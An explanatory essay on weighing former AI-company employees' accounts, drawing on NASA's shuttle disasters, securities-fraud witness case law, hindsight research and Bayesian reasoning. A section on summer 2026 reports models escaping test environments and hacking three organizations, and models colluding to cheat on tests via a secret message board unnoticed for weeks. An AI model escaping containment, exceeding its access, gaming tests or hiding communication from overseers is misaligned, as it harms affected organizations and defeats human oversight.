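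NASA's safety staff were no better placed. The agency had cut their numbers and handed more of their work to contractors, and they had no money or authority to run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. Both groups heard about problems that engineers had defined as serious, but the engineers had not defined this one as serious. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way the organization's structure concealed the seriousness of the problem from the people responsible for oversight. The structure affected both whether people received information and how they interpreted it.

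On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting because of the forecast cold. Thirty-four people in three places discussed this by telephone for several hours. Managers normally asked engineers to prove that a launch was safe, but this time they asked for proof that it was unsafe, and the engineers didn't have enough data to show that. Thiokol withdrew its recommendation. Nobody had told a safety representative about the call, and the rest of NASA didn't know about it. Some participants had relevant information but kept quiet because they were far from the technical discussion in location, expertise or rank.

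In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Vaughan joined the staff of the investigation and found the same pattern. This time far more people had access to the evidence, because a video of the strike circulated throughout the agency during the 16-day flight. But NASA had treated foam damage as a routine maintenance problem since the first shuttle flight, so the wider access didn't help enough. Worried engineers had written a series of memos about the O-rings, which a person leaving NASA in 1985 could have pointed to. There were no such memos about the foam, so a person leaving in 2002 might have had nothing to point to.

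Vaughan's account doesn't fully clear the managers. The engineers on the call said the launch was dangerous, so structural secrecy explains the managers' resistance less well than it explains why the objection went no further. NASA's volume also shows how schedule pressure influenced those managers. A pattern from two shuttle accidents can't establish that a given AI company has the same problem.

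Asking what each person was in a position to see helps with conflicting accounts. Suppose a Thiokol engineer and a NASA safety official had both resigned the day after the *Challenger* launch and spoken to reporters. The engineer could have said, from direct knowledge, that his team had advised against launching, and the official could have said, just as honestly, that he had heard no objection. A reader who trusted only the official would have believed that the disaster surprised everyone. One who trusted only the engineer might have concluded that NASA's top administrators had gambled with the crew's lives, although the engineer had no way of knowing what those administrators had heard.

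### Which roles could know which claims

The table below applies the same reasoning to six jobs at an AI company and five common claims. It shows what a person in each job would normally know firsthand. A particular person may know more, for instance because they changed teams or sat in on a meeting.

| Role | "A test was skipped" | "A result was overruled" | "The board was misinformed" | "There is no plan" | "The culture is careless" |
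|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher (trains the base model) | Seldom | Seldom | No | Only that her team never received one | For her own team |
| Safety evaluator | Yes, for tests assigned to her | Often the result and the release, less often the reason | Only if she saw the board's briefing | For testing | For her team and those waiting for its results |
| Security engineer | Yes, for security tests | Yes, for security findings | Only on security briefings she saw | For security | For security habits across many teams |
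| Policy lead | What the company promised, seldom what it ran | Yes, if she attended the release meeting | If she drafted the briefing and knew the facts | Yes, if the plan needed her approval | For the managers she dealt with |
| Data annotator (labels or rates examples) | Only if the test used her ratings | No | No | No | For her own instructions and deadlines |
| Board member | No, relies on reports | Only if the board discussed it | What the board heard, not whether it was true | Whether the board ever received one | For the executives she dealt with |

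No job gives a firsthand view of all five. The claim that a board was misinformed is especially hard for one person to support because it depends on both what the directors heard, which a board member knows, and what was true, which an evaluator may know. If an evaluator says that a model failed a test and a director says that executives reported a pass, the two accounts together can establish that the board was misinformed, which neither could alone.

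An evaluator whose result was overruled may also have seen only part of what happened. She may know that she recommended a delay and that the company released the model on schedule, but not whether managers ignored her, added a safeguard, or asked a second team to repeat the test. She can report the recommendation and the release with confidence, but to say that managers dismissed her finding, she needs to know what happened in between.

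The annotator's row has few entries, but an annotator can be the person best placed to check a narrow claim. If a company promises that experts will check its model's answers about dangerous chemicals but gives the job to annotators without a chemistry degree, those annotators know this before the chief executive does.

Almost any former employee can offer some support for the claim that "the culture is careless", but nobody can fully support it. Someone may describe her own team accurately and then extend the description to thousands of people she never met. Asking which teams she worked with, and for how long, usually shows how much of the company her evidence covers. The same applies to a former employee who says that everyone at the company takes safety seriously.

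### Claims that something never happened

A person who saw only part of a company's work can still establish that an event took place, because a claim like "I watched them release the model before the test had finished" requires only one observation. Establishing that something never happened requires much wider knowledge. To support the claim "They never ran the test", the person would have to know about the work of every team and contractor that might have run it.

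Suppose a company releases 100 models and runs a certain test on 80 of them. An employee on a neighboring team hears about 30 percent of the tests, so she hears nothing about 56 tested models and the 20 untested ones. If she assumes that none of those 76 models were tested, she will be wrong about 56 of them, or 74 percent. A colleague who coordinates testing hears about 95 percent of the tests, which leaves four tested models and the 20 untested ones. The colleague could say "I never heard of a test" about those 24 models just as sincerely, but the same assumption would be wrong for only four of them, or 17 percent.

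A person's access can matter more than her confidence, and for some claims even a junior employee has all the access she needs. A claim that something didn't happen is strongest when it couldn't have happened without the speaker's involvement. If a company's procedure requires a certain employee's signature before release, and the release went ahead without it, she can say that the company didn't follow the procedure without knowing what the other teams did.

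Homewood and colleagues list four kinds of information that an outside reviewer could use to check compliance, and the list is equally useful for judging how much an employee could rule out.

- **Structural:** how the company says it governs itself, such as organization charts.
- **Procedural:** how it means to carry out its policies, such as internal reports and system documentation.
- **Operational:** how staff actually follow the procedures, which a reviewer could learn from interviews.
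- **Technical:** the models, code and monitoring systems themselves.

A policy lead may know the first two kinds thoroughly, while an engineer may know only the fourth. If the policy lead says that the company has no procedure for pausing training, she is probably right. If she says that engineers have never paused a training run, one of them would need to confirm it.

A company can sometimes settle whether a document exists by publishing it. A former employee might say that the company has no plan for a model that resists being shut down. If the company then publishes a plan dated before she left, she was wrong that none existed, though she may have been right that the relevant staff had never seen it. If the company publishes nothing, that is only weak evidence for her claim, because companies keep many real plans confidential.

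Reassurance depends on claims of this kind too. A loyal employee who says "The company has always kept its commitments" is claiming that no violation ever happened, which requires as wide a view as a critic's claim that the company never tests anything.

### Tenure and leaving date

How long somebody worked at a company limits the comparisons she can make. A person who spent eight months there can describe those months but doesn't know firsthand whether things were better before. A long-serving employee can compare periods, but only for the places where she worked. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reports that Jacob Coxon said he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic over three years. He could compare the two companies but had less time to learn about each.

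People can also lose a vantage point without leaving the company. The *Financial Times* reported that by July 2026 DeepMind had moved most of the researchers who wrote its AlphaFold2 paper to other work within about a year. Someone who moves from protein research to a commercial chatbot still works at DeepMind, but her knowledge of protein research starts to go out of date once she moves.

A company keeps changing after a person leaves, so her account of it can go out of date. At least four in five of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, so an employee who left at the end of 2024 had never worked with most of them. She may hear secondhand news from former colleagues, but those who stay in touch with a critic are probably not typical of the staff.

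A former employee's direct knowledge can go out of date quickly, as the case of OpenAI's preparedness team shows. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI disputed the report that it had disbanded the team at the end of July, and The Next Web added the denial to its article. A team member who left in June would be a good witness to how the team assessed models in the spring, but would have no direct knowledge of whether it still existed in August. On that question, a junior employee who was still there in August would be a better source than a famous one who had already left.

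An old account can still be useful. If a company promised in 2024 to finish certain tests before release, a person who left that year can still show that it broke the promise. But if someone who left 18 months ago says "The company is ignoring its own rules," that is a claim about the company at the time they left, and a reader needs other evidence that it is still true.

### The courts' test for unnamed employees

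American courts often have to decide how seriously to take an anonymous former employee. Shareholders who sue a company for fraud need inside information, which a 1995 law made much harder to get. They must describe the fraud in detail in their complaint, but usually can't demand the company's documents until a judge has let the case proceed. Mark (2014), in *Recanting Confidential Witnesses in Securities Litigation*, compares this combination to a vise. Shareholders' lawyers responded by looking for current and former employees who would talk anonymously.

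The leading case is the Second Circuit's *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), about the clothing retailer AnnTaylor. Shareholders accused the company of keeping old, nearly worthless clothes in warehouses and valuing them as if they would sell. According to the complaint, the old stock grew from about 10 percent to 34 percent of all inventory, while executives told investors that inventory was "in good shape". Internal reports distributed at Monday meetings separated the old stock from the new, but the public accounts did not. A lower court had dismissed the case, in substantial part because the shareholders had not named their inside sources.

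The appeals court disagreed and sent the case back. It held that shareholders need not name their sources if other facts in the complaint, such as documents, provide enough support. If they have to rely on the sources, they must describe them in enough detail to make it probable that "a person in the position occupied by the source would possess the information". The court protected names because exposure could deter informants or bring retaliation against them. It did not decide whether the AnnTaylor complaint was detailed enough.

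This test only decides whether a case can continue, so a witness can pass it and still be wrong. It covers David Schum's question about access but not his questions about honesty and accuracy. A reader can still apply it to any account of an AI company, including one from a named person, by asking for each claim whether someone in that job, on that project and in those months would probably have known.

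The eight people who told the *Financial Times* about OpenAI's shortened safety testing were better placed to know some things than others. The newspaper described them only as familiar with the process. Someone who ran the tests would certainly know how many days she had, but to know that she had tested an earlier version of a model, she would need to compare it with the version the company released. "A contractor who tested the model in the three weeks before release" would be a much more useful description than "a person familiar with the matter", and it might still protect the person's identity.

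Mrinank Sharma was in a position to know about the defenses he helped build at Anthropic, which his letter describes. It is less clear that he could see the pressures he attributed to "we", because a safeguards researcher would know about his own team but not necessarily about the company. Job titles are weaker evidence of what someone saw at a company like OpenAI. A court can usually infer from the title "regional sales manager" that a person saw sales figures, but where information tents restrict projects to cleared staff, the reader has to know which projects a researcher had clearance for.

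### How unnamed witnesses hold up

The best evidence on whether these witnesses tell the truth comes from cases in which somebody later identified and questioned them. In *City of Pontiac General Employees' Retirement System v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (S.D.N.Y. 2013), Lockheed argued that several witnesses had taken back their statements or denied making them. Judge Jed Rakoff ordered five of them to testify in court, along with the investigator who had interviewed them.

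Two of the five witnesses confirmed the substance of the complaint's account, although they thought it had lost some nuance. The other three denied most or all of it. One, a former division president, swore that he had spoken to the investigator for only five minutes, until telephone records showed a second call of at least 50 minutes. Another remembered a call of three or four minutes, but the records showed one of about 65. Rakoff concluded that the investigator had reported the conversations accurately. He thought some witnesses had let themselves be drawn into stating guesses as facts, and then felt pressure to deny what they had said.

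The lawyers wrote the one clearly false statement in the complaint, which was that, according to one witness, two top executives received information about the troubled division directly from its head. The investigator's notes show that the witness could only "surmise" this. The judge relied partly on the lawyers' statement when he let the case against the two executives proceed. News reports about AI companies can mislead readers in the same way, because an employee's "they probably knew" can become "they knew" in a headline.

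In a case against Boeing, the complaint described a witness as the company's senior structural analyst engineer and chief engineer, and said he knew about stress tests on a new airliner. In fact, he had never been a Boeing employee. He had worked for a contractor, and he denied ever working on that model. The lawyers first spoke to him six months after filing the complaint. Someone in the job they described would have passed the position test, so the test works only if somebody checks that the witness held the job.

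People disagree about how often such witnesses fail. Mark quotes lawyers who think witnesses commonly take back their statements, but his own review of cases suggests that this happens less often than people say. In a lawsuit against the medical company Medtronic, a court compared the later statements of 13 witnesses with the complaint and found the differences "mostly innocuous". In another, against the bank holding company BankAtlantic, a court found no reason to think that the claims attributed to five of six witnesses lacked support. The defendant had challenged the witnesses in all of these cases, so the cases can't provide a failure rate for unnamed witnesses in general.

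Judges have also disagreed about how much to trust unnamed witnesses beforehand. In 2007 a federal appeals court in Chicago wrote that such witnesses might be lying or might not exist, and that their claims should usually be given much less weight. About six months later the same court accepted unnamed witnesses in another case because there were many of them and their jobs, as described, put them in a position to know the facts firsthand.

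A much larger study supports the idea that position matters. In *When Employees Speak Up*, Chen, Wang and Zheng (2026) examined 1,447 shareholder lawsuits filed between 2002 and 2022, 45 percent of which used information from unnamed employees. Accountants were more likely to appear in cases about accounting violations, and salespeople in cases about false revenue. It seems that either lawyers look for people whose jobs match the claim, or such people are more willing to come forward.

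Lawsuits with these witnesses were also about 12 percentage points more likely to settle and took 38 percent longer. That doesn't show the witnesses were right, since none of the 1,447 cases went to trial. Chen and colleagues also found more of these witnesses at companies with poor employee ratings. Badly run companies may have more fraud to report, or unhappy employees may be more willing to talk, and the ratings can't separate these explanations.

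The method is still used against technology companies. Bloomberg Government's *Negating Former Employees’ Confidential Witness Testimony* (2025) describes lawsuits that follow when a company's layoffs coincide with a fall in its share price. As AI companies go public, their former staff may become witnesses in such cases, where defendants have a strong incentive to check what they say.

### Accounts that share a source

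Several people who each pass the position test can still provide only one piece of evidence if they all learned the fact from the same place. For example, Maginative, SiliconANGLE and City AM all reported on OpenAI's information tents, but all three relied on the same *Financial Times* article. A reader who found the three reports separately might wrongly think that three news organizations had confirmed the practice.

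Tracing the accounts back to their origin solves that problem, but it doesn't help when close colleagues interpret separate experiences in the same way. If one of them is mistaken, the others are probably mistaken in the same direction.

Statisticians have a formula for how much agreement of this kind is worth. Suppose that *n* people each estimate how careless a company is, and that each estimate misses the truth by some amount. If the errors are unrelated, they tend to cancel out, and the average of many estimates is much more accurate than one. If the errors are related, the part that everyone shares doesn't cancel. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The average of the group is then as accurate as the average of this many fully independent people:

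n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, accounts from 11 people are equivalent to about 1.8 independent accounts (11 divided by 6). Recruiting more people from the same group barely helps, because at that correlation the equivalent number can never exceed two.

### The Right to Warn signatories

The number 11 comes from a real letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which 13 current and former employees of AI companies published in June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six of the 11, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names. The five who signed by name were Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler.

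Nobody has measured how far their errors were correlated, so the 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Assumed correlation | Independent people to whom the 11 are equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

The correlation was probably well above zero. The 11 had the same employer, and several had worked on AI safety, so they probably agreed about the dangers of AI before they formed a shared view of OpenAI. They also signed the same text. But they had not all worked there at the same time. Ziegler left in 2021 and Kokotajlo in 2024, when the company was many times larger, so any agreement between them about how OpenAI treated its staff would be based on two different periods. Readers don't know the teams or dates of the six anonymous signatories, so they can't use them to judge the correlation.

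The correlation also depends on the claim. It may be higher than 0.5 for the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction, because the signatories were drawing on much the same arguments. It is lower for the claim that OpenAI's exit papers threatened people's shares, because each departing employee had received their own papers. If five of them describe their papers, their accounts are close to five separate observations, even if they are friends who agree about everything else.

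Most of the letter consisted of requests, such as protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to raise concerns. The number of people who signed these requests can't establish that OpenAI broke a commitment. A dated document from one signatory would have been better evidence of that than the signatures of the other ten.

Sources from a second company add more evidence than additional sources from the first. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. If 24 sources all had errors correlated at 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent sources. If 12 came from each company, with a correlation of 0.5 within each company and none between the two, they would be equivalent to about 3.7. The real figure would probably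 fall in between, because researchers move between the companies and take their opinions with them.

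## When the account was formed: memory and hindsight

Departing insiders write their accounts at different times after the events they describe. Jan Leike posted his in the week he left OpenAI, while Steven Adler left in late 2024 and announced his departure the following January. Memories can fade, and later news can make a decision look better or worse than it did at the time.

Three effects can change even an honest person's account over time. People remember their earlier views as closer to the outcome than they were, which is a form of hindsight bias. They judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew, which psychologists call outcome bias. After a break with an employer, they may also reinterpret ordinary events as signs of what was coming.

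### Remembering a forecast

Before US President Richard Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students at two Israeli universities to forecast the results. Each student gave a probability, from 0 to 100 percent, for each of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to write down the same probabilities again, or, if they had forgotten them, the ones they would have chosen at the time. The students then said which outcomes they believed had happened.

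For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students usually remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Without bias, about half would have done so. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 percent showed the expected error of remembering lower probabilities than they had given, which chance could explain.

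Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical remembered probabilities, and these give a rough idea of how far memories moved.

| Probability the student first gave | Remembered if the event seemed to have happened | Remembered if it seemed not to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 20% |
| 40% | 69% | 32% |
| 60% | 76% | 45% |
| 80% | 84% | 57% |

Ordinary forgetting explains part of this, because people who can't remember a number tend to guess something nearer the middle. But on the line for all events together, a forecast of 20 percent is remembered as only about 27 percent, far short of 61. Some of the points used to draw the lines come from five or fewer judgments, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

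The students had no career or quarrel to defend. Writing down a forecast didn't help them much either, since other students, who had made no forecast and had to say what they would have predicted, erred in much the same way. A former employee who once wrote a warning may therefore misdescribe it unless she rereads it first. The effect also appears outside politics. Blank and co-authors describe a later experiment in which people who had just learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia remembered having been more confident of this than they had been.

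These experiments tested people's memory of their own beliefs, so they give good reason to doubt a claim like "I always expected this to go wrong." They give much less reason to doubt "I received the test results two days after the launch," though that claim could be wrong for other reasons.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias doesn't require any failure of memory. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended badly for the patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or from permanent to temporary. The doctors judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

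The researchers had a practical reason to run this test. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, an APSF article on anesthesia safety, describes a project begun in 1985 that relied on reviewers to assess how far substandard care had contributed to the injuries in old malpractice claims. If the injuries influenced how those reviewers judged the care, the project would overstate how often it had been poor. The doctors in the experiment were experts judging their own field, so a former AI engineer's expertise is unlikely to protect her from the same error.

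Suppose a company cuts a safety test from ten days to four. A former employee may remember a busy week if the model causes no trouble, but may call the decision reckless if someone later uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. The decision was equally good or bad either way, because managers knew the same things when they made it. Lucky outcomes can also make a company's decisions look better than they were, as the space shuttle's safe returns did for NASA's decisions before *Challenger*.

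A reader can use the doctors' test by writing down what the managers knew at the time and then imagining the opposite result. If four days of testing would seem acceptable had nothing gone wrong, the criticism depends on the outcome.

### Reinterpretation after a break

Fischhoff and Beyth suspected that memories shift because people try to make sense of what happened. Facts that fit their explanation stand out, and people forget the others, play them down or reinterpret them. People also look for explanations for a resignation, so the same process can begin without an accident or scandal.

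Nolan (2025) reports in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Leike wrote he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders "until we reached a breaking point". That may be exactly how it happened, but he had stayed after each earlier disagreement, and some of them may have looked at the time like the arguments over priorities that any research manager has. A colleague who stayed could remember the same meetings without seeing them as leading to a break.

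People are often right to think differently about the past after learning how things turned out. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each color, so the chance that the next ball is blue is 50 percent. The fifth ball is blue. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the estimated chance of drawing blue next should rise to 4/7, or about 57 percent, because the fifth ball is evidence about what the urn contains.

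An employee who learns that a model escaped from a test should likewise think worse of the company's containment than she did before, but she would be wrong to say that she had thought so all along.

### Exit interviews and later answers

Research on exit interviews, in which a company asks departing employees why they are going, gives reasons to distrust even what people say on the day they leave, before their memories have had time to change.

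Zarandona and Camuso (1985) telephoned former employees 18 months after their exit interviews and asked again why they had left. *A Diversity Exit Interview/Survey for the Military* (Knouse, 2001) reports that the answers had changed significantly. The two researchers thought people had been less candid in the exit interview, because by the second interview they no longer had a reason to hide anything. In an earlier study at a women's clothing manufacturer, 59 percent of respondents gave different answers in a follow-up than in the exit interview.

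Departing employees usually err by being too positive. *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints* (König, Richter and Isak) cites studies from several countries in which leavers distorted their answers, often by holding back bad experiences and giving socially acceptable reasons for leaving. Many employees have nothing to gain by being honest, and *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview* (Giacalone, 1988) lists other possible motives, such as fear of retribution, worry about hurting colleagues and the wish to leave on good terms.

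But 18 months is also long enough for memories to change. Someone who first says "better pay" and later says "my manager" may have been hiding the truth at first, or may have come to blame the manager afterwards. In the clothing study, the people who gave the most accurate answers had left for reasons outside the company, such as a pregnancy or a spouse's job. They had nothing to hide, which suggests that many of the others had been hiding something. But a pregnancy is easier to remember than a mixture of grievances, so memory could explain the difference too.

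Researchers need information from before anyone resigns to separate the two explanations. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compares exit interviews at a hospital with a panel study, which follows a whole group over time and compares those who resign with those who stay. Exit interviews cover only the nurses who leave. If half of them blame the night shifts, the nurses who stayed may dislike those shifts just as much. A complaint about rushed deadlines at an AI company raises the same problem, because the people who stayed had the same deadlines.

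The listener also affects what people say. Giacalone asked 99 workers to imagine that they had resigned and to play someone with good or bad feelings about the company and about the personnel manager interviewing them. Feelings about the manager affected their willingness to discuss eight of the 12 topics, while feelings about the company affected only one. These workers hadn't actually resigned, but the result may help explain why the same person can sound so different in a farewell to colleagues and an interview with a reporter.

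A company's behavior in an employee's last few days may affect how much that person criticizes it later. König and colleagues surveyed 164 German employees who had left a job. The 67 who had an exit interview felt more attached to their old employer and were less willing to complain about it, although the interviews lasted only 26 minutes on average. Whether people had an interview also depended on how they had resigned, so the interviews may not explain the whole difference.

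The company's official record of why someone left is not a neutral standard for checking that person's later account. Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, compared a university's personnel files with answers from 325 former employees and 568 supervisors. Supervisors had to pick one reason from a list of 19 on the university's form, even if the employee had several. Campion also notes that an employer may write "quit" to spare someone it fired embarrassment.

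People are usually polite when they leave, so a warm farewell is weak evidence that someone was content. Criticism on the last day deserves some extra credit for candor because it goes against that politeness. A later account may be franker, but the speaker's memories have had longer to change.

### Four former OpenAI employees

A person's earlier writing, if it is dated, can show which views in their account they already held. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast shows that he expected rapid AI progress before he joined OpenAI, and his refusal to sign its exit papers shows that he distrusted its leaders by the time he left. In August 2024 he described a "chilling effect" on research, but it is harder to tell when he formed that view. An email in which he or a colleague complained about a blocked paper would show whether he saw it that way at the time.

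*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes the long post in which Miles Brundage announced his departure on 23 October 2024. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab" was ready for human-level AI, and added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He blamed corner-cutting across the industry partly on the difficulty of verifying how safe a company's systems are. His later work on independent audits and outside compliance reviews closely fits this explanation, and it is no harsher on OpenAI than his post was.

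Brundage's post may have been too polite, as exit interviews often are. Sam Altman had commented on earlier drafts, and OpenAI had offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models, though he had not yet decided whether to accept. The drafts would show whether he softened anything. Meyer suggests that the transfer of Brundage's economics team to a new executive may have been the "final straw", but Brundage did not say so. An outsider who knows that someone resigned can also interpret earlier events as leading to the resignation.

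Adler posted his warning at least several weeks after he left. He wrote that "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today" and that companies were pushing one another to go faster. Nolan notes that Adler posted this on the Monday when news about the Chinese company DeepSeek unsettled US investors. Many people were thinking about the AI race that day, so the post is weak evidence of what he was thinking when he resigned. A resignation letter from 2024 would be better evidence. But the delay does little to weaken his argument about racing, because readers can assess it without relying on his memory.

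Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years, told *The New York Times* that he had changed his mind and come to believe the company broke copyright law by training its models on copyrighted material. He described the earlier belief, that a research project could generally train on any data, as "the mindset at the time." Someone who remembers having held a different view is less likely to be projecting their present view onto the past, which makes his account of the earlier period more credible. It doesn't settle the legal question, and Meyer notes that plenty of copyright lawyers disagree with him.

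### The test-environment escapes of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's models had hacked three organizations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anyone who has described safety testing at either company since then probably knew about the escapes.

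A former employee who found a test environment slightly untidy at the time may now remember it as alarming. If memories of AI companies shifted as much as the students' did, someone who had put the chance of an escape at 20 percent would remember putting it at about 60 percent. She might also judge the people who designed the tests by what the models did, even if the design had seemed reasonable to her at the time.

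The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that in the spring, a group of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be answering cybersecurity questions began colluding to cheat and swapped notes on a secret message board. OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks. Given that delay, a later claim that "everyone could see it coming" needs support from something written earlier. The delay doesn't count against an employee who had warned that monitoring was weak, because she would have predicted it.

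Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig published their accounts in February 2026, so the escapes can't have influenced what they wrote. Jacob Coxon posted his on 8 September, after both disclosures. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) described the escapes alongside his resignation, so its readers learned of a bad outcome as they judged his warning. Some of them might have thought the same warning exaggerated if they had read it in June.

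According to MPR News, both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. This suggests they now considered the old safeguards too weak, but it does not show whether anyone had said so beforehand.

### Ranking evidence by date

When someone describes what she thought or said at a company, readers can rank her evidence roughly as follows:

1. **Dated documents**, such as a memo, a test report or a published forecast. They usually state a claim in full, and colleagues had a chance to dispute it at the time.
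2. **Messages sent at the time**, such as emails and chats. They record a reaction before anyone knew the outcome, but they are often short, and people can easily quote them out of context.
3. **Later recollection**, which includes most interviews, testimony and farewell posts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak security belongs in the first group, while his description of it on a podcast belongs in the third. The two documents Sharma mentioned in his letter would also belong in the first group if Anthropic released them.

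A dated document can still mislead if its author has chosen it from many. Suppose an employee writes 20 warnings about different problems, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of coming true, whatever her skill as a forecaster. The chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. If she publishes only a warning that came true, she will seem to have had remarkable foresight. To judge her foresight, readers need to know what else she warned about and how often she was wrong.

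Many true accounts have no documents behind them, because departing staff have to leave their files at work. Readers can then ask what the speaker would have said if nothing had gone wrong. If she complained to a friend in May 2026 about a four-day test, she held that view before the escapes became public, and the friend may be able to confirm it. If she first mentioned the test in August, the escapes may have made it seem important, or they may have reminded her of something that really was important. The delay is therefore a reason to look for records and other witnesses rather than dismiss the account.

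People who stayed at a company revise their memories too. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, part of the CIA, observes that intelligence analysts rarely seem, or let themselves seem, very surprised by the events they follow. AI executives have similar reasons to look prepared. After an escape, a manager may sincerely remember that her team had always treated containment as a serious risk. After a successful launch, she may remember a colleague's objections as milder than they were and forget that she had shared them. A company that says it foresaw a problem can support the claim by publishing a risk assessment dated before the problem occurred.

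## How much to change one's mind: over-crediting and dismissal

A reader who has considered a speaker's motives, access and timing still has to decide how far to believe the account. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, combines these considerations into one estimate of how probable the claim is. It requires three numbers: how probable the claim seemed before the account appeared, how probable such an account would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. Nobody can measure these for an AI company, so the examples below use invented figures to show which numbers change the answer and by how much.

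### Two accounts, one starting belief

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company broke a safety commitment. She can picture 1,000 such companies, of which 200 broke a commitment and 800 did not.

A former employee then writes that the company has lost its way and that everyone is in danger. At a large company, somebody is likely to publish such an account whatever managers do, as the at-least-one calculation for 1,000 leavers showed. Say the chance is 90 percent if the company broke a commitment and 60 percent if it didn't. Alarmed accounts would then come from 180 of the 200 companies that broke one and from 480 of the other 800. Of those 660 companies, 180 broke a commitment, so the reader's belief that this one did should rise from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

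Now suppose that a person who ran the tests names the model, the test that the company skipped and the release date. Such accounts are rare even at guilty companies, because the few people who know usually keep quiet. Suppose 30 percent of guilty companies produce one. A tester at an innocent company might also lie or misunderstand what she saw, so suppose 3 percent of innocent companies produce one too. Then 60 guilty companies and 24 innocent ones produce such an account, and belief that the company is guilty rises to about 71 percent.

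In odds, the same calculation takes one line:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the account if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. It is 1.5 for the alarmed account and 10 for the specific one. A belief of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 4, or 71 percent.

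If the company was guilty, the alarmed account was three times as likely to appear as the specific one. It is still much weaker evidence, because it would probably have appeared even if the company was innocent.

The starting belief matters too. A reader who began at 5 percent should reach about 34 percent after the same specific account, and one who began at 50 percent should reach about 91 percent. Both can be judging the witness correctly and still disagree about the company's record. They could settle some of that disagreement by checking how often the company has weakened its published promises. It would be a mistake to use the account twice, by raising the starting belief because somebody resigned and then multiplying by the likelihood ratio for the same resignation.

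If a second tester independently describes the same skipped test, the reader can multiply her odds by 10 again, which takes her from 71 percent to 96 percent. If the second tester only heard about it from the first, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and her belief should stay near 71 percent.

### The value of silence

Readers can apply the rule to silence by asking how likely it was that nobody would speak.

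| What the reader learns | Chance if the company broke a commitment | Chance if it did not | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarmed account appears | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| A specific account appears from someone with direct access | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| No alarmed account, where staff speak freely | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| No alarmed account, where staff are afraid | 70% | 80% | 18% |

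Where staff speak freely, silence is quite strong evidence in the company's favor. It changes the odds by a factor of four, while an alarmed account changes them by a factor of only 1.5. Where staff are afraid to speak, a guilty company produces an alarmed account 30 percent of the time and an innocent one 20 percent, so silence is likely in either case and barely changes the odds.

Critics' silence is much weaker evidence in a company's favor when the company has threatened them. If OpenAI's exit papers kept former staff quiet before May 2024, their silence in those years should count for little in OpenAI's favor.

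The lack of a *specific* account is weak evidence of innocence, even at an open company. With the figures used above, 140 of the 200 guilty companies and 776 of the 800 innocent ones would produce no such account, so belief in guilt falls only from 20 percent to 15 percent.

### Where motive and access enter

A grievance mainly raises the chance that someone would make the claim even if it were false, because an angry person is more likely to lie or to see an ordinary delay as a scandal. A job at a rival has the same effect when the rival would gain from the claim. Poor access lowers the chance that someone would make the claim if it were true, because a person who never saw the tests would seldom learn that the company had skipped one.

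| The speaker who makes the specific claim | Chance if true | Chance if false | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access, no known interest | 30% | 3% | 71% |
| Direct access, job at a rival that gains | 30% | 6% | 56% |
| Direct access, strong grievance | 30% | 10% | 43% |
| Poor access, no known interest | 6% | 3% | 33% |
| Direct access, strong grievance, a document others can check | 30% | 1% | 88% |

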